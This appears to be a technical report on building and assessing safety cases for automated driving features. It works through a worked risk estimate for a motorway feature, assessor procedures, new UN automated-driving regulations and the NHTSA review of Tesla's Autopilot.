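*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, distinguishes several types of claim, including constraint-based claims, which hold only under stated conditions. "Fails less than once in a million hours" is a claim of this type, so anyone who quotes the figure in a summary or an advertisement should quote the limits with it.

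An assessor has little basis for choosing between these structures by their results. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases is effective. An assessor can more usefully check whether the chosen structure has a place for every claim the system depends on, and add any missing claims.

### Adding up the risk

Together, the numbered claims give a rough estimate of how often the feature causes harm. In this example, the three million hours without a dangerous failure give an upper bound of one failure per million hours, and the developers assume that every such failure does harm. The car leaves its operating limits once in 500 hours and fails to recognise 1% of these exits. Drivers fail to take over after 15% of the exits that the car recognises, and the fallback fails 1% of the time when the car needs it. When the car misses an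 exit, or when both takeover and fallback fail, harm follows 5% of the time.

| Route to harm | Calculation per hour | Harmful events per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fails within its limits | 3 / 3,000,000 | 1.00 |
| The car misses an exit | 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 1.00 |
| The car recognises an exit, but takeover and fallback both fail | 0.002 × 0.99 × 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 2.15 |

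The total is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If 100,000 cars each use the feature for 500 hours a year, this is about 107 harmful events a year.

Reducing missed exits would help more than improving takeovers. Halving the share of missed exits would cut the total by 23%. Raising the share of successful takeovers from 85% to 99% would cut it by only about 6%, because the fallback catches nearly all the failures. Without any fallback, failed takeovers alone would cause about 15 harmful events per million hours.

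Some inputs are much harder to support than others. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about eight years to cover three million hours. A maker will probably want to include simulated hours, or hours driven with earlier software, and then has to show that those hours are equivalent. The 5% harm rate is also difficult to measure, because nobody can stage hundreds of real exits in traffic and count the collisions. If the true rate is 10%, the total rises to 3.3.

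The estimate also combines several upper bounds. Clean tests can supply four of them: the failure rate within limits and the shares of missed exits, failed takeovers and failed fallbacks. A method with 95% confidence gives a bound that is too low up to 5% of the time, so at least one of the four could be too low up to 20% of the time. To have 95% confidence in all four together, the developers would need about 4.4/*n* instead of 3/*n* for each bound. For the first claim, this means 4.4 million hours without a failure.

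Whether 2.15 is low enough depends on a target that engineers cannot set alone. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" outside the scope of their guidance. They describe a UK Law Commission consultation that asked whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Habli and colleagues propose an ethics argument to address whether the people affected, or their representatives, accept such trade-offs. These people include the occupants of the car behind, who did not choose to buy the motorway feature.

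An average can also meet a target while one situation remains dangerous. Loba and colleagues distinguish acceptance criteria for overall performance from criteria for particular scenarios. The motorway feature might meet an overall limit of three harmful events per million hours. But once the car has missed an exit, the chance of harm is one in 20, which might well fail a criterion for that scenario.

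### One cause behind several failures

The calculation treats the failures as unrelated, but fog can cause two of them at once. In the original design, the camera that detects stopped vehicles also judges the visibility. If fog accounts for a fifth of all exits and the car misses nearly all of these, the share of missed exits rises from 1% to about 20%:

0.002 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 20 harmful events per million hours

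Adding the other two routes brings the total to about 21 harmful events per million hours, roughly ten times the earlier figure. This is optimistic because it still assumes a harm rate of 5%, although the camera can no longer detect what is ahead. At a harm rate of 20%, missed exits alone would cause 80 harmful events per million hours.

If the developers had staged all 300 exits in rain, the tests would not have revealed the problem. Staging 60 of them in fog would probably have revealed it within the first few runs. If the developers add a visibility sensor that does not use the camera and recognises 95% of the exits caused by fog, the share of missed exits falls to 1.8%, and the total to about 2.9.

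Under SACE, teams should look for common causes like this throughout development. One practical way is to list everything each claim depends on and look for items that appear under more than one claim. The camera supports claim 1 because it detects vehicles, claim 3 because it measures fog, and claim 4 because the fallback uses it to find the hard shoulder. The stored map supports claims 2 and 4. A power supply or a clock may support all the claims.

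Takeover and fallback depend on each other in a less obvious way. Multiplying 15% by 1% assumes that every failed takeover leaves the fallback ready to act. But a driver who looks up in alarm, seizes the wheel and swerves has failed to take over safely and has also switched the automation off. If this happens in 5% of recognised exits, and the other 10% of failures consist of drivers who do not respond, the third route becomes:

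0.002 × 0.99 × (0.05 + 0.10 × 0.01) × 0.05 = 5 harmful events per million hours

The total rises to about 7. An interface that hands over control only to a driver who is looking at the road, and keeps some steering support afterwards, would reduce the total. Faster takeovers might increase it.

A display can pass the car's errors on to the driver. Many cars show a picture of the surrounding traffic, drawn from the output of their own sensors. If the camera and radar miss a lorry, the picture shows an empty lane. A driver who glances up from a film at the display sees that empty lane and a symbol showing that the system is active, and may go back to the film. The driver could have discovered the error only by looking through the windscreen.

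The 5% harm rate may assume such a driver. Suppose a missed exit would cause harm 10% of the time if nobody intervened, and the developers halved this figure because they expected half of all drivers to notice. If the display reassures drivers so well that only one in ten notices, the harm rate is 9% and the figure for the route through missed exits rises from 1 to 1.8. The developers should therefore estimate harm without any help from the driver. They should claim a benefit from drivers noticing only if trials with the real display have measured it.

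Drivers also adapt to the system's reliability. Suppose better sensors halve the number of exits. That should halve the harm from failed takeovers, but drivers who receive fewer requests may trust the car more and respond worse. If the share of takeovers that fail doubles from 15% to 30%, the benefit on this route disappears. A tenfold reduction in exits would still help, because the share that fail can rise at most from 15% to 100%, less than sevenfold. Rising trust is therefore not a reason to reject better sensors, but the developers cannot reuse takeover results from the less reliable version. Drivers' adaptation matters much more in a car without a fallback.

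### The dispute over multiplying the numbers

Separate safeguards tend to fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

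Part of the reason is that some conditions make both takeovers and fallbacks more likely to fail, and averages hide this. Suppose 10% of exits happen in difficult conditions, where 60% of takeovers and 9% of fallbacks fail. In the rest, 10% of takeovers and 0.1% of fallbacks fail. The averages are still 15% and about 1%, as in the original calculation, but takeover and fallback now both fail in about 0.55% of exits instead of 0.15%.

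Related research concerns arguments with several "legs", or separate lines of reasoning for the same claim. For claim 1, one leg could be the three million hours of driving and another an analysis of how camera and radar cover each other's failures. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled an idealised argument that combined testing with verification. In one plausible case, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. In others, a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it.

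That result can arise because favourable evidence can cast doubt on an assumption. If three million hours pass with no recorded dangerous failures, the car may be excellent, or the software that records failures may not work. A second set of perfect results from the same software could reasonably make an assessor more suspicious. Two legs of an argument therefore help most when they share no equipment or assumptions.

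The case against calculating confidence in whole arguments is even stronger. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found little evidence that the techniques gave trustworthy answers and showed that they could give implausible ones. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues called the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. In many situations, they expect reviewers to work through the defeaters until none remains a significant source of doubt, and then to judge confidence adequate without a number. Loba and colleagues mention a newer proposal by Herd and Burton to carry uncertainty through an argument using subjective logic, which represents how much is unknown as well as how likely a claim is.

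A sum also omits any route to harm that nobody listed. The calculation for the motorway feature does not include the case where a driver wrongly believes that the feature is on. If this happens once in 10,000 hours and causes harm 5% of the time, it adds 5 harmful events per million hours, which is more than the original total. An owner who used the feature for 500 hours a year would make the mistake about once in 20 years, so a short trial would be unlikely to reveal it.

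Dong and colleagues defend numerical claims, arguing that the behaviour of ML functions is uncertain enough to require explicitly probabilistic ones. They also argue that developers have to show that the probability of a failure is below a threshold, not that it is zero, because every practical application accepts some risk. Their framework uses hazard studies and fault trees to divide a target for the whole system into targets for its ML components. A team that refused to set such targets would still have to decide how reliable the camera must be, but without showing its reasoning.

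This is a good reason to do the calculation, but 2.15 is not a reliable prediction. The calculation is most useful for finding the assumptions that matter. It shows, for example, that a shared camera might raise the risk tenfold, which nobody could tell from the sentence "the car reliably recognises its limits". The safety case should therefore present the total alongside the results for fog, unprepared takeovers and mistaken drivers, and use the worse figure wherever the developers have no evidence of independence.

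For some pairs of failures, the developers can use a bound that does not assume they are independent. Two failures cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. If the fallback fails in 1% of exits, takeover and fallback fail together in at most 1% of exits. Using this bound raises the third route from 0.15 to 1, and the total to about 3. The bound is safe only if the 1% covers every exit in which the car needed its fallback, including those in which the driver had switched it off.

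### Whether an arrangement supports the design or hides its weakness

Operating arrangements can make a safety case look stronger without making the car safer. Suppose the developers add a sentence to the handbook telling drivers to watch for stopped vehicles, then assume that drivers will prevent half of the failures within the limits. The total falls from 2.15 to 1.65, although the car is unchanged and drivers may still be reading instead of watching the road.

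An assessor can test an operating arrangement by removing it from the safety argument. The developers should be able to state how the design would perform without the arrangement, and they should have evidence that the arrangement works in the situations where the design fails.

The rain limit passes this test. The developers acknowledge that they have no miss rate for heavy rain, and the limit restricts the feature to conditions they have tested. The car measures rain with a sensor that works independently of the camera. The takeover request for worn lane markings passes only if drivers have taken over successfully in trials with rain, low sun and other alerts, not just on a clear, dry road.

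The timing of an operating arrangement can also reveal that it is weak. Loba and colleagues criticise writing the argument only after the design is complete, and report the concern that such arguments are built around whatever evidence already exists. A team that finds a gap at that stage cannot easily change the sensors, but it can quickly add a warning or a limit. An assessor should ask when each arrangement entered the safety case and which test result came just before it. A limit added late may be sound, but it needs the same evidence as one added early.

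The fog limit in the original design fails the test because it depends on the same camera that may not see a stopped lorry in fog. The car uses that camera to recognise the fog, so the limit is least likely to work when the driver most needs it. Excluding fog therefore only moves the problem from claim 1 to claim 3, and the 300 staged exits in rain provide no evidence that the car can recognise fog. Once the car has a separate visibility sensor, and the developers have tested it in fog, the car can keep to the limit.

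## Reviewing the argument and keeping it true in service

The makers of the motorway feature wrote its safety case to get it accepted, so an assessor who reads it from front to back follows the argument in the order they chose. It is better to start with the limits, the human actions and the handbook warnings, because these are where operating arrangements usually fail.

### The assessor's procedure

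The assessor checks each limit against the tests that support it and the software in the cars on sale. For the rain limit, the assessor counts the logged tests near the boundary. Suppose the log contains 3,000 tests without a miss, but only 40 of them took place in rain of 2 to 4 mm per hour. The full set rules out miss rates above 0.1%, but those 40 tests rule out only rates above about 7% in such rain. The assessor also checks that the released software stops the feature at 3 mm per hour, because somebody may have changed the value after the engineers wrote the report.

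The assessor next marks every claim that is true only if a person does something. Claims about the takeover are obvious examples, but others depend on people without mentioning them. For example, "Camera calibration follows windscreen replacement" depends on a mechanic in a workshop that the maker may not control. For each act, the assessor asks who tested it and on whom. The table gives illustrative findings for the motorway feature.

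| Human act | Evidence in the safety case | Assessor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over when lane markings fade | 19 ordinary drivers, all successful, none holding a phone | Supports 85% for drivers with empty hands. Repeat with phones |
| A mechanic recalibrates the camera after fitting a new windscreen | An instruction in the repair manual | Nobody tested it. The feature should stay off until the camera passes a check |
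| A second owner learns the limits | A lesson that ran once, for the first owner | No evidence. The car should repeat the lesson for each new driver |
| The owner replaces worn tyres | An assumption in the stopping distance | Measure braking on tyres at the legal minimum |

A test by the maker's own interface team can still be used as evidence. Because that team chose the scenarios and defined success, the assessor should watch recordings of the failed runs and of any runs the team excluded. Draft guidance for the new UN rules calls for test users who reflect the people who can be expected to use the system, with testing "not limited to engineers", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission proposed this wording and encouraged makers to show how they calculated the number of participants. On the same day, it proposed removing participant numbers from the guidance on fallback tests.

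Finally, the assessor looks for failure modes that the team has handled by adding a warning to the handbook, without justifying that choice. The assessor can find these quickly by comparing successive versions of the hazard log and the handbook. Suppose trials of the motorway feature produced three false hard brakings in a million kilometres, when the requirement allowed one. The team then added the sentence "The car may occasionally brake hard for an object that is not there" to the handbook and closed the entry in the hazard log. The sentence is true, but it does not reduce the danger to the car behind. The team has to show which design changes and limits it considered and why it rejected them.

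Some gaps justify a condition instead of a refusal. If nobody tested the feature in spray, the maker can keep it to dry roads until somebody has. An assessor should refuse the safety case if:

- a limit has no tests near its boundary, or neither the car nor the user can tell when conditions reach it;
- preventing serious harm depends on a human act that nobody has tested with ordinary users, and no fallback covers its failure;
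- a warning is the only measure against a serious failure, and the maker cannot explain why a design change or an enforced limit would not work;
- the maker has no means of discovering in service that one of the main assumptions is false.

The last ground applies even if every test was good, because the assessor accepts assumptions about years of use that no test before sale can confirm.

### What Regulation 185 and its global twin require

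UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 apply the same technical requirements under two different treaties. Both rely mainly on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The authority's reviewers therefore do work much like that described in the procedure above.

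The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A June 2026 proposal to amend the global text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to describe how each feature responds to failures, for example through fallback, redundancy or the removal of automated functions. They would also have to document the limitations of every simulation tool.

Reviewers can check the claims with their own tests. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they may draw scenarios from the safety claims and place them inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For the motorway feature, a reviewer could test what happens as fog thickens and visibility drops below 250 metres, since the original design used the same camera to detect vehicles and judge fog.

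The safety management system is the maker's organisation for keeping the product safe. It must cover development, production, deployment and monitoring after sale, and auditors examine it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Auditors could ask who reads reports of failed takeovers and whether that person can stop a software release. Makers must also report critical and significant occurrences in service, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

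SAE proposed a narrower reading of unreasonable risk in service, under which a performance problem would qualify only if its frequency and severity created such a risk "within the declared ODD", according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. Makers would then not have to treat every small deviation as a safety defect. But when the motorway feature fails to detect that it has left its operating limits, any resulting harm happens outside the ODD. An assessor should make sure the maker counts those events too.

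Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after the vote on 24 June 2026. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027. A UN official told AFP that it would be January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

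The United Nations (2026) sent governments notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation becomes law six months after the notice, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because the parties that voted in June were unanimous.

GTR 26 has no comparable date. The vote in June established the regulation, and each party to the 1998 Agreement is now expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. On 30 July 2026, China published a mandatory national standard that applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The next day, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance in the United States. The consultation runs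 until 31 July 2027, and the possible topics include safety cases and remote assistance.

The UN working group's original texts omit several subjects that it has left for its next phase, including remote assistance, a common vocabulary for describing ODDs, and signals to people outside the vehicle, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The group also plans to improve the provisions on in-service reporting, safety cases and software updates. Intermediate drafts are due by January 2028 and final ones a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has also asked the group to consider cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Until rules on remote assistance exist, a maker whose cars depend on remote staff has to make that part of the safety argument without them.

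### In-service measures and thresholds

The safety case for the motorway feature predicts how often certain events will happen, so the maker can check the predictions against data from the fleet. Some of the thresholds come from the previous section's estimate of harm, 2.15 events per million hours. The example assumes the maker has promised to keep that rate below three. All figures in the table are illustrative.

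| Measure | Safety-case value | Investigate above | Restrict the feature above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits from the limits | 2 per 1,000 hours | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Missed exits | 1% of exits | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Failed takeovers in which the driver swerves | None in the estimate | 0.4% of exits | 0.8% |
| Alerts ignored for the full ten seconds | 15% of requests | 20% | 30% |
| Use against instructions, such as sleeping or covering the camera | 1 per 1,000 hours | 2 | 4 |

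At a rate of 1%, missed exits contribute 1.00 harmful event per million hours, and the other routes contribute 1.15. If the other routes stay the same, the total reaches three when missed exits rise to 1.85%, so that is their threshold. If several measures rise together, the total may pass three before any one of them reaches its threshold, so the maker should also recalculate the total every month.

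The two rows on takeovers need different thresholds because only a driver who swerves switches off the fallback. In the original estimate, the total would stay just under three even if no driver responded to the chime, but would exceed three if drivers swerved in only 0.9% of exits. The thresholds for ignored alerts and for use against instructions are matters of judgement. These two measures show whether drivers still use the feature as the handbook describes.

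The car cannot count the times it left its operating limits without detecting it, because it would have issued a takeover request if it had detected them. The maker has to find these cases afterwards by comparing each car's recorded time and position with weather-radar data and roadworks records. Radar does not measure fog well, so the maker may need people to review a sample of stored images for it.

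Crashes alone would reveal a problem too slowly. At 2.15 harmful events per million hours, 1,000 cars would produce about one a year. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, therefore examines leading indicators, which measure near misses and risky behaviour. It used a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, against 0.832 for time to collision. But the data set covers human drivers, and an automated car may keep a safe distance from every vehicle except one it fails to detect. The maker therefore has to show that such an indicator also predicts the automated system's crashes.

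### Software updates and new regions

A change to the car can immediately make a sound safety case false. The next table shows how four changes to the motorway feature would affect its safety case.

| Change | Limits | Handbook | User tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top speed on dry roads from 95 to 110 km/h | The car needs 109 metres to stop but detects vehicles at 100 | Gives the wrong speed | The car travels 306 metres in ten seconds instead of 264 |
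| Retrain the camera network | The count of tests without a miss starts again | May give the wrong number of takeover requests | Drivers may respond differently if false alerts become more common |
| Replace the chime with a spoken message | No change | Describes a sound that no longer exists | The takeover trials used a different alert |
| Sell the car in Britain | Some motorways have no permanent hard shoulder for the fallback | Needs local terms and road rules | Drivers sit on the other side of the car |

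Replacing the chime invalidates the takeover trials, which are the main evidence that drivers respond. It looks like the smallest of these changes, and a team that reviews only changes to driving software might miss it. The maker can avoid that oversight by recording which version of the software, display and handbook each test used. Anyone who changes one of them can then find the claims that need new evidence.

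*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes an impact assessment, renewed testing and an updated safety case in its process for managing changes. Monitoring after release should give an early indication if the system responds differently from the one that was approved, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

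Makers often send an update to a small part of the fleet first, but this reveals only common problems. If 1,000 cars receive it and each uses the feature for 500 hours a year, they produce about 19 exits a week. The developers would probably notice if the exit rate doubled. But at a miss rate of 1%, the cars would miss only about one exit every five weeks, so a week without a missed exit is almost no evidence that the update detects exits reliably. The developers therefore have to repeat the staged exits before they release the update to everyone.

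The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI in vehicles that would cover data, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid a new approval for every model update. Requiring a separate approval for each minor correction could delay safety fixes, and a manufacturer with a good process can determine which tests an update needs. An assessor should still ask to see the test results for at least some recent updates, because the process does not replace the tests.

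### How US regulators examined Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. For years, Tesla's cars checked for this supervision mainly by sensing the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation after 11 crashes involving Teslas that were using Autopilot or its cruise control at scenes where emergency crews were already working.

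By June 2022 the agency had found 16 such crashes and had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 830,000 cars. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed records from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although the cars had registered hands on the wheel. In nine of the 11, the car gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact. Most of these drivers had met the interface's requirements but were still not ready to brake.

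NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault, which left 467. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, and 14 people died in these crashes. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

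The agency concluded that Tesla was an outlier among comparable makers because it combined weak checks on driver engagement with a system that drivers could use very widely. The car did not enforce the handbook's limit on road types either, so each operating arrangement relied on another weak one.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. The remedy, a software update, made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autopilot's steering function away from highways, and suspended the function after repeated inattention. The update did not confine the function to highways. Consumer Reports found in its first tests of the update that a driver could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered.

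In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a query into whether the remedy worked. It had learned of crashes in cars with the update, and its own early tests had raised concerns. It listed 20 of the crashes in a letter to Tesla that May. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The query was still open at the end of 2025.

Evidence from other makers' cars suggests that Tesla's problem was an extreme case of a common one. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems, including a pre-recall version of Autopilot. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In an IIHS field study published later that year, volunteers driving a Volvo were more likely to use a phone, eat or do something similar when its Pilot Assist system was on. IIHS and its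 affiliated data institute also found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents crashes.

Tesla says Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who remains responsible for the car. It told the NTSB that ODD limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. This fits the definition of Level 2, but it makes the whole argument depend on the driver's judgement and attention, which the crash review showed to be unreliable.

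Tesla also cites its own crash statistics. For the last quarter of 2022, it reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million miles when drivers of its cars used neither Autopilot nor its active safety features. Neither these figures nor the 467 crashes in NHTSA's review show whether Autopilot is safer or more dangerous than manual driving, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and NHTSA did not compare crash rates. NHTSA also found that Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device had deployed, which happens in only about 18% of crashes reported to US police.
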